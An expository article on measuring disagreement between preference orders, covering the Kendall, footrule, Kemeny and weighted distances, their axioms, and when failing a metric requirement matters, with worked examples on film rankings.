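# Measuring disagreement between two preference orders: distances, their axioms, and when a distance should not be a metric

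## Preference orders and what an unranked pair can mean

A distance between preference orders is a number that measures how much two people disagree in ranking the same things, such as films, election candidates, laptops or search results. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of preference and choice, though statisticians, voting theorists and computer scientists have contributed much of it. Most of the early work assumed that each person had ranked everything. People seldom do, and it is less obvious what the distance between incomplete rankings should be.

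Ha and Haddawy (2003), in *Similarity of personal preferences*, introduce the problem with a film-goer called Xaviera. She watches two television critics review *Kiss of the Dragon*, which Ebert likes and Roeper doesn't. Xaviera agrees with both most of the time, but lately somewhat more with Ebert, so she goes to see the film. She decides by comparing how much she disagrees with each critic. With two critics she can do this intuitively, but a recommender system that has to find the closest match among thousands of users needs a number for each pair of users, with smaller numbers for closer tastes.

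Most of the recommender systems that Ha and Haddawy reviewed started from numerical ratings, which are an awkward way to record taste. Someone who gives a film five out of five and then sees a better one has no higher score to give, and may have to re-rate earlier films. Ratings also provide no way to record that Xaviera likes *Black Orpheus* more than *Lambada* without scoring both films. A preference order needs only comparisons of this kind.

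### Types of order

For three films a, b and c, "a above b" means that a person prefers a to b. A *linear order* ranks all the items without ties. Three films have six linear orders: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, with the best film first. A *weak order* also ranks all the items but allows ties, so a might come first, with b and c tied for second. Computer scientists often call this a bucket order because it sorts the items into ranked buckets, with tied items in the same bucket.

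A *partial order* may leave pairs unranked. It must meet two conditions: if a is above b, then b is not above a; and if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. The order on {a, b, c} that contains only "a above b" meets both, but it is not a weak order. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, give the condition it fails. In a weak order, whenever x is above y, any other item z must be below x or above y (or both). Here a is above b, but c is neither below a nor above b. Equivalently, in a weak order, if x shares a bucket with y and y shares one with z, then x shares one with z. In this example, c is unranked against both a and b, but a and b are ranked against each other.

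There are 19 partial orders on three items. Thirteen are weak orders, including six linear orders. The six that are not weak orders all have the shape just described, with one ranked pair and a third item unranked against both.

A *top k list* ranks a person's k best items and leaves the order of the rest open. Such lists are common, and Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, mention a search engine that returns only its top 20 documents and a recommender that suggests five items.

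| Type | Example on {a, b, c} | Ranked pairs | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear order | a, then b, then c | a above b, a above c, b above c | none |
| Weak order | a, then b and c tied | a above b, a above c | b and c |
| Partial order | a above b, nothing more | a above b | a and c, b and c |
| Top 1 list | a, the rest left open | a above b, a above c | b and c |

The weak order and the top 1 list in the table have the same ranked pairs. They differ only in how a reader interprets the lack of a ranking between b and c.

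### Completions

A *completion* (or linear extension) of a partial order is a linear order that agrees with every ranked pair in the partial order. For three films a, b and c, the order "a above b" has three completions: cab, acb and abc. Film c can go anywhere because it isn't ranked against a or b. If a partial order contains no ranked pairs, every linear order is a completion, so there are six completions for three films and 3,628,800 for ten.

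Authors differ over whether a completion may contain ties. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, allow them, and call a completion "strict" when it adds no ties. For them, "a above b" has five completions: the three linear ones, one in which c ties with a, and one in which c ties with b. Ha and Haddawy define their distance through extensions that may contain ties, then compute it with linear ones. Here, "completion" means a linear completion unless stated otherwise.

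### Indifference, incomparability and missing information

Suppose three people all rank film a above films b and c, but none of them has ranked b against c. Anna likes b and c equally. Ben has thought about it and can neither put one above the other nor call them equal, since b is a documentary about a famine and c is a farce. Carla prefers one of them, but nobody has asked her which. Their recorded preferences are identical, but the unranked pair means *indifference* for Anna, *incomparability* for Ben and *missing information* for Carla.

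Indifference is common, and ignoring it can do harm. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, describes a community of three that must choose between planting trees and building a playground. One member prefers the trees and the other two are indifferent. If each can name only one project, the two indifferent members may both name the playground. The playground then wins by a majority, although the trees would have made one person better off and nobody worse off.

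To see how often people are indifferent, Gerasimou let 138 laboratory subjects tick as many options as they liked on each of 50 menus, all drawn from six pairs of gift cards. A subject who ticked everything on a menu stood to receive one of its items at random, and so risked getting a worse item unless all were equally good to that person. On menus of two, subjects ticked both about 16% of the time. The choices of 100 subjects were reasonably close to those of someone with a complete ranking, and 83% of these subjects had at least one indifference in their best-fitting ranking. The design assumes that subjects have complete preferences. A subject who found two pairs of cards incomparable might also tick both, and the analysis would count that as indifference.

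*Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2007) gives two examples of incomparability. A reader may judge a biography and a novel by standards too different to combine, and a buyer may be unable to rank a fast, expensive laptop against a slow, cheap one. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish such cases from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this test with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither better. The legal career is then improved a little, say by a slightly higher salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. If the person still cannot rank them, the original careers were not equal.

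Philosophers dispute what the test establishes. Some hold that the careers stand in a definite order and the person just doesn't know what it is. Others think it is indeterminate which of "better", "worse" and "equal" applies, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth positive relation, "on a par". We can measure distance without settling most of this dispute, but the ignorance objection matters because the test, although it can rule out indifference, can't by itself distinguish Ben, who has no ranking to find, from someone who has one and hasn't yet worked it out.

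A pair can be unranked simply because information is missing. Pini and colleagues mention preference interviews that are still under way and people who keep part of their ranking private. Ha and Haddawy point out that people tend to watch, and therefore rate, films they already expect to like. The unranked pairs in film ratings are therefore not a random sample of all pairs.

### How the record loses the difference

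Pini and colleagues use a separate sign for each case. A pair can be ranked either way, tied, incomparable or unknown, and an unknown pair may turn out to be any of the others, including incomparable. Few records distinguish all these cases, and some methods of analysis produce the same unranked pair from quite different causes. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives two examples in which options have scores on three criteria.

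In one example, an option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria, unless it falls short by two points or more on any of them. (1, 1, 0) beats (0, 0, 2) on two criteria but is vetoed because it loses the third by two points, while (0, 0, 2) wins on only one. So neither is at least as good as the other, even though the analyst knows every score and the whole rule. In the other example, the analyst knows only that a woman prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that a score shared by both options never affects her ranking. She must then also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but the analyst can't infer how she ranks (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), so that pair stays unranked too. Asking her more questions would help here, but more questions would not change the result in the first example.

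People's choices don't always show whether they are indifferent between two options or can't compare them, either. In *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2022) count an option as a possible choice if the person prefers no other available option to it. By that standard, someone indifferent between all options and someone who can compare none of them have the same possible choices from every menu.

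Even an explicit tie is ambiguous, and Corsi and Urbano found two traditions for interpreting it. The inventors of rank-biased overlap, a measure of similarity between rankings, assumed that tied items really share a place. Statisticians have tended for more than a century to assume that a strict order exists and that a tie means the observer doesn't know it. The choice affects a lot of data, since 77% of the runs submitted to the TREC Web evaluations of search engines from 2009 to 2014 contained ties.

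The opposite error is to record a ranking where the person has none. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) is about surveys that force people to pick one of two options. These surveys record a pick made out of indifference or inner conflict the same way as a firm judgment, so the data contain no unranked pair to show the difference.

Papers also use the same symbols and terms differently. Pini and colleagues write ∼ for incomparability, while Ha and Haddawy write it for indifference. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) uses "incomparability" for a lack of information, which Pini and colleagues treat as distinct from incomparability. Ha, Le and Haddawy, in *Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (1998), had a separate sign for "not specified". Five years later Ha and Haddawy stored partial preferences as a strict order alone, yet still required any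 scoring of the items to give equal scores to items between which the person is indifferent. They defined indifference only as neither item being above the other. Taken literally, this means that if a is above b and a third item c is not ranked against either, no scoring is valid, because c would have to score the same as both a and b, while a scores higher than b. They clearly meant something looser, and in a footnote they attribute the gaps in the order to incomplete information about the person.

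What a gap means also determines whether a completion can match the person's preferences. For Carla, one of the completions abc and acb is her actual ranking, but the analyst doesn't know which. For Anna, both are wrong because each adds a preference she doesn't have; her true order ties b and c. For Ben, both completions and the tie are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes another case, which doesn't neatly fit any of the three, in which a person has not made up her mind and could settle the question either way. Either completion might become her ranking, but neither is her ranking yet.

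The pairs that a record ranks can sometimes limit what its unranked pairs mean. If a record covers a, b and c but ranks only a above b, the two unranked pairs can't both be cases of indifference, because c would then be as good as a and as good as b, even though a is better than b. This assumes that indifference is transitive, and there are well-known doubts about that. A coffee drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups in a row of 1,000, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, and still much prefer the first cup to the last.

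### The requirements on a metric

A *metric* is a distance that meets a short list of requirements. Michel Marie Deza traces the notion to Maurice Fréchet in 1906 and Felix Hausdorff in 1914, and notes that the triangle inequality is already in Euclid. Here, d(x, y) is the distance between two orders x and y.

- Non-negativity: d(x, y) is never below zero.
- Indistinguishability of identicals: d(x, x) = 0.
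- Distinguishability of non-identicals: if x and y differ, d(x, y) is not zero.
- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- Triangle inequality: d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z).

Many authors, including Ha and Haddawy, combine two of these axioms by requiring the distance to be zero exactly when the orders are identical. The first axiom requires identical orders to be at distance zero, and the second requires different orders to be at a nonzero distance. Tufts University's *Note on the metric axioms*, written for the study of similarity in psychology, lists the first but not the second.

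Two artificial measures show that neither requirement implies the other. A measure that gives every pair of orders the distance 0 meets every requirement except distinguishability of non-identicals. One that gives every pair the distance 1, including pairs of identical orders, meets every requirement except indistinguishability of identicals. The triangle inequality holds for it because 1 is less than 1 + 1. Ha and Haddawy's measure for incomplete preferences also fails indistinguishability of identicals. It puts two identical incomplete records at a positive distance, though it never puts two different records at zero.

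## Distances between complete orders and the axioms behind them

### Six ways to compare two linear orders

Suppose Dora ranks three films abc and Emil ranks them bca. Both prefer b to c, but Dora puts a first and Emil puts it last. There are at least six common ways to measure this disagreement, and they give different results because each responds to a different kind of change.

The *Kendall distance* is the number of pairs that two linear orders rank in opposite ways. Dora and Emil reverse two pairs, a with b and a with c, so their distance is 2. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one order into the other. Here, abc becomes bac, then bca. Each swap reverses only one pair, so two reversed pairs need two swaps. The distance is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who wrote about it in 1938, but Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization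 of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use back to Cramer in 1750 and list many other names for it, including swap distance, inversion metric and bubble-sort distance. Computer scientists often call it "Kendall tau", but statisticians use tau for a correlation, the share of pairs on which two orders agree minus the share they reverse. For Dora and Emil, tau is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

*Spearman's footrule* is the total number of places that items move. Film a moves two places, and b and c move one each, so the footrule is 4. The psychologist Charles Spearman treated ranks as numbers that can be subtracted, while Kendall used only the order of each pair of items. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, consider Kendall's approach more satisfactory for judgments that aren't quantities.

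The *Euclidean distance* also starts from ranks. Dora gives a, b and c the ranks (1, 2, 3) and Emil gives them (3, 1, 2). The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, and the distance is the square root, about 2.45. Squaring makes one large move count for more than several small ones with the same total. Spearman's rank correlation uses the sum of squares without the root, and that sum is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. It is 2 from abc to bac and 2 from bac to bca, but 6 from abc to bca.

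The other three measures do not depend on how far items move. The *Ulam distance* is the smallest number of items one has to take out and put back elsewhere to turn one order into the other. Moving a to the end turns abc into bca, so the distance is 1. The *Cayley distance* is the smallest number of swaps needed when any two items, not just neighbours, may change places. Hadjicostas and Monico (2015), in *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities*, give Cayley's rule that this distance equals the number of items minus the number of cycles. Here a goes to c's old place, c goes to b's and b goes to a's. These moves form one cycle, so the distance is 3 − 1 = 2. The *Hamming distance* is the number of places that hold different items, which here is 3.

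Longer lists separate the measures more clearly.

| Distance | abc and bca | abc and cba | Ten items, top one moved to the bottom | Ten items, top and bottom ones swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 2 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Footrule | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Euclidean | 2.45 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 12.73 |
| Ulam | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cayley | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Hamming | 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The Ulam distance suits lists in which a few items are out of place and the rest are in order. The Cayley distance suits errors that swap items, such as two mixed-up labels. Neither measures taste well. Under the Cayley distance, cba is closer to abc than bca is, although someone who ranks the films cba disagrees with Dora about every pair. The Hamming distance has the same fault. Most work on preferences therefore uses the Kendall distance or the footrule.

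### Choosing between Kendall and the footrule

Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the two can't drift far apart. If K is the Kendall distance between two linear orders and F is the footrule, then

K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

The footrule is at most 2K because K swaps of neighbours are enough to turn one order into the other, and each swap moves two items by one place, which changes the footrule by at most 2.

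For the lower bound, we assign each reversed pair to one of its two items. Suppose p starts above q and ends below it. If p ends at or below q's starting place, we assign the pair to p, which has moved down to or past that place. Otherwise we assign it to q, which has moved up past p's final place. Each pair assigned to an item corresponds to a different place that the item reached or passed, so an item never has more pairs than the number of places it moved. The number of reversed pairs is therefore at most the total number of places moved.

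Diaconis and Graham also proved the stronger bound K + C ≤ F, where C is the Cayley distance. For abc and bca this gives 2 + 2 ≤ F ≤ 4, so the footrule must be 4. Hadjicostas and Monico note that F equals 2K exactly when no three items appear in fully opposite order in the two rankings. The rankings abc and cba do reverse three items, so their footrule is less than 2K = 6, and it is in fact 4.

The Diaconis–Graham inequality helps in finding a consensus, the ranking with the smallest total distance from a group's rankings. Under the Kendall distance this problem is NP-hard (Bartholdi and colleagues, 1989, as reported in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, 2021), so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time. The problem is much easier under the footrule. For each item and each place, one adds up how far the members' ranks for the item are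 from that place, then assigns items to places so that the overall total is as small as possible. Cook and Seiford (1978), in *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation*, found their consensus by solving an assignment problem of this kind. By the inequality, the footrule consensus has a total Kendall distance at most twice the smallest possible.

Agreement within a factor of two is less reassuring when searching for a user's closest match, because the two distances can pick different candidates. Suppose a user ranks four films abcd, and the candidates are cdab and dbca. The Kendall distances are 4 and 5, so cdab is closer. The footrules are 8 and 6, so dbca is closer. Such conflicts should be uncommon across all possible rankings. The correlation between the two measures over random rankings approaches 3/√10, or about 0.95, as lists grow longer, according to Ekhad, in *Explicit Expressions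 for Many mixed moments of the Number of Inversions*. But a recommender compares the candidates nearest to a user, where small differences determine which one is closest.

The footrule also distinguishes less finely between orders that are far from the original. With ten items, its largest value is 50, and all 14,400 orders that move the five best items into the bottom half reach it, whatever the order within each half. The largest Kendall distance is 45, and only the exact reverse reaches it.

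### Ties and the Kemeny distance

People often like two films equally, so a distance for weak orders has to compare a tie with a strict ranking. The simplest way is to write each order as a set of ordered pairs (x, y), where x is at least as good as y. Dora's order abc is the set {(a, b), (a, c), (b, c)}. If she liked b and c equally, the set would also contain (c, b). We omit pairs of an item with itself, such as (a, a), because they belong to every order and don't affect the comparison.

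The *Kemeny distance* between two orders A and B is the size of their symmetric difference, the set of ordered pairs that belong to exactly one of them. Emil's bca is {(b, c), (b, a), (c, a)}. It shares only (b, c) with Dora's set, which leaves two pairs on each side, so the distance is 4. Each reversed pair adds 2, so on linear orders the Kemeny distance is twice the Kendall distance. A pair tied in one order and strictly ranked in the other adds 1. If Dora ranked a first and tied b with c, her order would be at distance 1 from abc and 5 from Emil's.

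The mathematician John Kemeny wrote the distance differently, scoring each pair +1, −1 or 0 depending on whether its first item came before, came after or tied with the second. His distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's scores. Mirkin and Fenner show that this equals the symmetric difference, which they find counter-intuitive because one form has three possible scores for a pair and the other has only two. Checking one pair at a time makes the result less surprising, since both forms give 2 for a reversal and 1 for a tie against a strict ranking.

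The set form makes it easy to prove that the distance is a metric. The distance is a count, so it can't be negative. A set differs from itself in no pairs, so d(A, A) = 0. If A and B differ, at least one pair belongs to only one of them, so the distance is at least 1. The definition treats A and B alike, so the distance is symmetric.

The remaining axiom is the triangle inequality. If a pair is in A but not in C, then any third order B either contains the pair and differs from C on it, or lacks the pair and differs from A on it. The same reasoning applies to a pair that is in C but not in A. Every pair that adds 1 to d(A, C) therefore adds at least 1 to d(A, B) + d(B, C), so d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

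The proof does not require the sets to be weak orders, so it also works for partial orders and even cyclic preferences. It also shows that the triangle inequality becomes an equality exactly when B contains every pair that A and C share and no pair that both lack.

### Kemeny and Snell's axioms

Kemeny was interested in group decisions. If three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so majority voting on pairs produces a cycle. Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. In this example, each voter's own ranking has a total Kendall distance of 4 and the other three possible rankings each have 5, so the voters' three rankings tie.

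The proposal needs a distance, and Kemeny did not want to pick one arbitrarily. In 1959 he listed conditions, five by Can and Storcken's count, that any reasonable distance between weak orders should meet. In 1962 he and Laurie Snell published the proof that only one distance meets them all.

- Metric: the distance meets all the requirements on a metric.
- Neutrality between items: renaming the items in both orders does not change the distance. Renaming a as c, b as a and c as b turns abc and bca into cab and abc, so those two must be equally far apart.
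- Additivity along "between" orders: if B lies between A and C, then d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C).
- Irrelevance of agreed segments: if two orders agree on the items at the top or the bottom, removing those items does not change the distance. The distance between abcde and abced is the distance between de and ed.
- Unit of measurement: the smallest distance above zero is 1.

An order B is between orders A and C if it meets three conditions. B must keep whatever A and C agree on, including ties. Where one of them ranks a pair and the other ties it, B may do either but may not reverse the ranking. Where A and C rank a pair in opposite ways, B may rank it either way or tie it. For example, bac is between abc and bca because it keeps their one agreement, b above c, but acb is not because it puts c above b.

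Additivity narrows the choice of distance far more than the other conditions do. All six distances in the table are neutral metrics for which agreed segments are irrelevant, and each can be rescaled so that its smallest positive value is 1, but only the Kendall distance is additive. On the path from abc through bac to bca, the two Ulam distances add up to 2, but the direct distance from abc to bca is 1. On the same path, the Euclidean distances add up to 2.83, compared with a direct distance of 2.45, and the Hamming distances add up to 4, compared with 3. The footrule and the Cayley distance fail on the path from abc through bca to cba. The footrule distances add up to 6, compared with a direct distance of 4, and the Cayley distances add up to 3, compared with 1.

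### Why only one distance is left

The proof for linear orders is short. By neutrality, swapping the items in first and second place always costs the same, whichever items they are. Call this cost r, and let s be the cost of swapping second and third place. There are two ways to go from abc to cba by swapping neighbours:

- abc, bac, bca, cba, which costs r + s + r;
- abc, acb, cab, cba, which costs s + r + s.

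Each step reverses one more pair and never changes it back, so every order on a route is between those before and after it. By additivity, both totals must equal the distance from abc to cba, so 2r + s = 2s + r, which gives r = s. In a longer list the same argument applies to any three neighbouring places, so every swap of neighbours adds the same distance. Any two linear orders have a route between them that reverses each disputed pair once, so the distance between them is the distance for one swap times the number of disputed pairs.

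The axioms also determine the distances to a tie. With two items, the tie is between ab and ba. Swapping the names a and b turns ab into ba and leaves the tie unchanged, so by neutrality the tie is equally far from both, and by additivity it is halfway between them. The unit condition sets each of these distances to 1, so a full reversal has distance 2.

With more items, Can and Storcken take a linear order P and a weak order R. They break all of R's ties in two ways, once to agree with P and once to disagree with it. R lies halfway between the two resulting linear orders, and this determines its distance from P. A similar construction gives the distance between two weak orders.

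None of these steps uses the irrelevance of agreed segments. Kemeny and Snell relied on that condition in almost every lemma, but Can and Storcken proved that it follows from the other conditions. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, proved the same for linear orders and conjectured it for orders with ties.

The remaining four conditions are all necessary, because for each one Can and Storcken give a measure that breaks it and meets the other three. One measure counts every disagreement about a favoured item twice, which breaks neutrality. Another gives any two different orders the distance 1. This breaks additivity, because the distances from abc to bac and from bac to bca add up to 2, but the distance from abc to bca is 1. The third doubles the Kemeny distance, which breaks the unit condition. The fourth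 isn't a metric, because for some orders of two items it gives a different value in each direction.

### Axioms for partial orders

Kenneth Bogart adapted the axioms to partial orders in 1973. He allowed unranked pairs but no ties, and the symmetric difference is again the only distance that satisfies his modified axioms. The partial order "a above b" is at distance 2 from Dora's abc, which has two more pairs, and at distance 4 from Emil's bca. An order on three films with no ranked pairs is at distance 3 from every linear order, so it lies halfway between each linear order and its reverse.

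Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, allow ties and unranked pairs in the same order. They keep the metric, neutrality, additivity and unit conditions. They replace the irrelevant segments condition with a weaker one, which says that if two orders differ on a single pair, their distance is what it would be if those two items were the only ones. They also add an axiom that the distance from an unranked pair to a ranked one equals the distance from an unranked pair to a tie. Their distance equals Bogart's when there are no ties, and Kemeny and Snell's when there are no unranked pairs.

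Two items, a and b, have four possible orders: a above b, b above a, a tie, and the empty order, which doesn't compare them. The tie and the empty order lie between the two strict rankings, and by neutrality both are halfway, at distance 1 from each strict ranking. The other axioms don't determine the distance between the tie and the empty order. The new axiom sets it to 1 as well.

Roy and Slowinski (1993), in *Criterion of distance between technical programming and socio-economic priority*, needed to compare a priority list of ten villages and farms awaiting a water supply with the order in which each of nine construction plans would connect them. Both the list and the plans could contain ties and incomparable pairs. Roy and Slowinski objected to the symmetric difference of "at least as good" relations because it puts a tie as far from incomparability as a strict preference is from its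 reverse. A tie between a and b contributes two ordered pairs and incomparability contributes none, so the two differ by 2, just like a above b and b above a.

| What two people hold about a pair | Symmetric difference | Cook and colleagues | Roy and Slowinski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite rankings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A ranking and a tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ranking and incomparability | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A tie and incomparability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

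The table puts all three on Kemeny's scale. Roy and Slowinski chose the middle of the range their conditions allow because they saw no argument for any other value. Their value, 1.5, breaks additivity because incomparability is between two opposite rankings in Kemeny and Snell's sense, but the distances through it add up to 3 instead of 2.

Anna and Ben both left films b and c unranked, Anna because she likes them equally and Ben because he can't compare them. If a record keeps Anna's tie as a tie, the distance between Anna and Ben is 2 or 1, depending on the column. If it keeps only strict rankings, as Bogart's orders do, the distance is 0. Carla, who has a ranking that nobody asked about, fits none of the rows, because all these axioms concern the preferences a person has and don't cover gaps in what an analyst knows.

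### Is additivity a fair demand?

Additivity requires that when one order lies between two others, its distances to them add up to the distance between those two, just as the two parts of a journey from Milan to Naples add up to the whole if Rome is on the straight road. What this requires in practice depends on the meaning of "between", which Kemeny and Snell defined pair by pair. Someone who accepts their definition has already accepted most of what leads to measuring distance by counting pairs.

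Betweenness can also be defined by rank, so that B is between A and C if each item's rank in B lies between its ranks in A and C. The footrule is then additive, because the distances each item moves from A to B and from B to C add up to the distance it moves from A to C. The order bac is between abc and bca under both definitions, but bca is between abc and cba only under Kemeny and Snell's, since b is second in both abc and cba and first in bca. Cook and Seiford's 1978 axioms likewise lead to a unique distance other than Kemeny's, which for complete rankings is the footrule. Kemeny and Snell's axioms therefore show that anyone who prefers the footrule has to reject pairwise betweenness, but they don't show that the Kendall distance is better.

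We have good reason to accept it for preferences, because a preference order records comparisons between items and a rank only summarizes them. For example, adding a new film at the top of everyone's list changes the rank of every other film but none of the comparisons between those films.

Counting pairs can also lose information that a group's rankings contain together. Suppose three judges each sort four items into two buckets. The first puts a above b, c and d, the second puts a and b above c and d, and the third puts a, b and c above d. The second judge's ranking has a total Kemeny distance of 6 from the three judges, while abcd, the ranking they seem to support together, has a total of 8. Two of the three judges tie a with b, and two tie c with d, so separating these pairs adds disagreements. Mirkin and Fenner found the same pattern for survey scales that run from "strongly agree" to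 "strongly disagree". When they split such a scale into its two-bucket versions, the Kemeny consensus was one of the middle splits rather than the original scale. They conclude that Kemeny's rule is rather insensitive to the data and that other methods are needed alongside it.

### Weights for places and items

A more common complaint is that a swap at the top of a list should count for more than one at the bottom. Farnoud and Milenkovic give the example of a list of the ten best cities to live in, which begins Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto, Calgary. Swapping Toronto with Calgary and swapping Melbourne with Vienna both give lists at Kendall distance 1 from the original, but only the second swap changes the top city. They also cite data on search results, where the first link gets far more clicks than the second and the differences further down are much smaller. Nishimura and Ok make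 a related objection, based on the choices that people with different orders would make. They list Burak Can's *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014) among the works that share this view.

Kemeny and Snell's condition on agreed segments rules out giving places different weights, because it gives every swap of neighbours the same weight. Dropping that condition is not enough, since additivity also forces the two routes between abc and cba to have the same total weight. Giving places different weights therefore requires weakening additivity as well, as Farnoud and Milenkovic do. They require only that, when two linear orders disagree on more than one pair, there is at least one other order between them whose distances to the two add up to the distance between them. They also allow different orders to be at distance zero. With neutrality, these conditions leave a family of *weighted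 Kendall distances*. Each swap of neighbours has a weight that depends on the places involved, and the distance between two orders is the smallest total weight of any route between them.

Suppose swapping the top two of three films adds 1 to the distance and swapping the bottom two adds 0.5. Then the distance between abc and bca is 1.5. The shortest route from abc to cba goes through acb and cab and has length 2, while the route through bac and bca has length 2.5. So bca is still between abc and cba, but it is no longer on a shortest route. The triangle inequality always holds, because joining two routes gives another route, and the shortest route between the same endpoints can't be longer.

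For the cities, Farnoud and Milenkovic multiply the weight of a swap by 0.9 for each place further down the list. Swapping Melbourne with Vienna has weight 1, and swapping Toronto with Calgary has weight about 0.73. (The paper gives 0.66, which multiplies by 0.9 one time too many.) They leave open how to choose the weights in general, but suggest using click rates for search results and experiments for voting. They also point out that readers of a list of a hundred cities may care about the worst ten as well as the best ten, so the weights need not keep decreasing down the list.

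Some swaps can have zero weight. If only the swap between tenth and eleventh place has positive weight, the distance measures how far two top tens differ in membership. Two lists with the same top ten items are then at distance zero, even if they order those items differently, so the distance is deliberately a pseudometric.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, adjust the count of reversed pairs, first by weighting items so that errors about a highly relevant document count more. Each reversed pair adds the product of its items' weights to the distance. If a, b and c have weights 1, 2 and 3, the distance between abc and bca is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. The weighted footrule is 10, again within a factor of two. Fixed item weights preserve additivity, since a given pair always adds the same amount when reversed, but they break neutrality, because renaming the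 items can change the distance.

Their weights for places work less well. Each item gets a factor equal to the average weight of the boundaries it crosses, or 1 if it stays where it is, and a reversed pair counts as the product of its two items' factors. Take weights of 1 and 0.5, as before. From abc to bca, a crosses both boundaries and gets 0.75, b crosses the first and gets 1, and c crosses the second and gets 0.5. The pairs ab and ac are reversed, so the distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125.

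This measure violates the triangle inequality, although Kumar and Vassilvitskii state that it satisfies it. From abc to cba, a and c both get 0.75 and b gets 1, so the distance is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5625 = 2.0625. The distance from abc to cab is 1.125, and from cab to cba it is 0.25, so the route through cab totals 1.375, which is less than the direct distance. This happens because an item's factor depends on which two orders are compared, so the same reversed pair can add less to the total in two steps than in one. The shortest-route version is a better choice for anyone who needs a metric with weights for places.

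Similarity between items is a third reason to weight pairs. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, so swapping them in a ranking hardly changes which countries seem good to live in. Swapping two nearly identical search results also hardly matters. Kumar and Vassilvitskii multiply each reversed pair by a number that measures how different the two items are. Their similarity-weighted Kendall distance satisfies the triangle inequality whatever those numbers are, because the inequality holds for each pair separately. The corresponding footrule satisfies it only if the differences between items form a metric.

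## What each requirement on a metric is for

Ha and Haddawy note that many researchers have argued against routinely using measures that are not metrics. Several well-known early recommender systems nevertheless used one such measure, Pearson's correlation coefficient. Whether failing a requirement matters depends on the task, because each requirement serves a different purpose and few tasks need all of them.

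Non-negativity is redundant because it follows from the other requirements. The triangle inequality gives d(x, x) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, x), and by symmetry the right-hand side is 2d(x, y). Since d(x, x) = 0, d(x, y) can't be negative.

### Identical orders at distance zero

Suppose a program can't store ties and breaks each one at random. Anna and Finn both rank film a first and like b and c equally. Half the time the program ranks b and c in opposite ways for the two of them, so their average Kendall distance is 1/2 even though their preferences are identical. This measure therefore violates indistinguishability of identicals, which requires the distance between identical orders to be 0.

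The error grows with the number of ties. Two users who like ten films equally are an average distance of 22.5 apart, out of a possible 45. That is also their average distance from any linear order, so a search for the closest match to one of them would not favor the other. Users with many ties would also be less likely to meet a fixed cutoff, such as counting two users as alike if they differ on at most five pairs.

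The program wrongly treats indifference as a hidden ranking. If nobody had asked about b and c, as in Carla's case, two identical records could hide a real disagreement, which is why Ha and Haddawy want a positive distance between such records.

### Different orders at distance zero

*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a system for advising pregnant women on tests for Down's syndrome. Its model has 22 possible outcomes. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much a person values it, and the *expected utility* of a strategy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is under that strategy. Asking every patient for all the numbers takes too long, so the system sorts stored utility functions into clusters, places a new patient in a cluster with a few easy questions,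 and bases its advice on that cluster's representative utility function.

Clustering needs a distance. The Euclidean distance between two lists of utilities would count a rare outcome, such as a miscarriage, as heavily as a common one. Chajewska and colleagues instead measured how much a person would lose by following a strategy that is best for someone else. If EU(u, s) is the expected utility of strategy s for a person with utility function u, and s(u) is that person's best strategy, the *utility loss* and the distance are

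UL(u, v) = EU(u, s(u)) − EU(u, s(v)),

d(u, v) = ½ [UL(u, v) + UL(v, u)].

Choosing a film shows how this works without any probabilities. Three people value three films as follows.

| | Film a | Film b | Film c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gus | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hana | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Fay and Gus have the same favourite, a, so neither loses anything by following the other, and their distance is zero. Yet they have strong and opposite preferences between b and c. Ha and Haddawy object that a "clear winner" of this kind makes the measure uninformative. If a sells out, Gus's next choice is worth nothing to Fay. But a system that recommends one film from a fixed list does not need the rest of their rankings, and a is the right recommendation for both. The zero is a defect only if the list may change or if someone wants to know how similar their tastes are.

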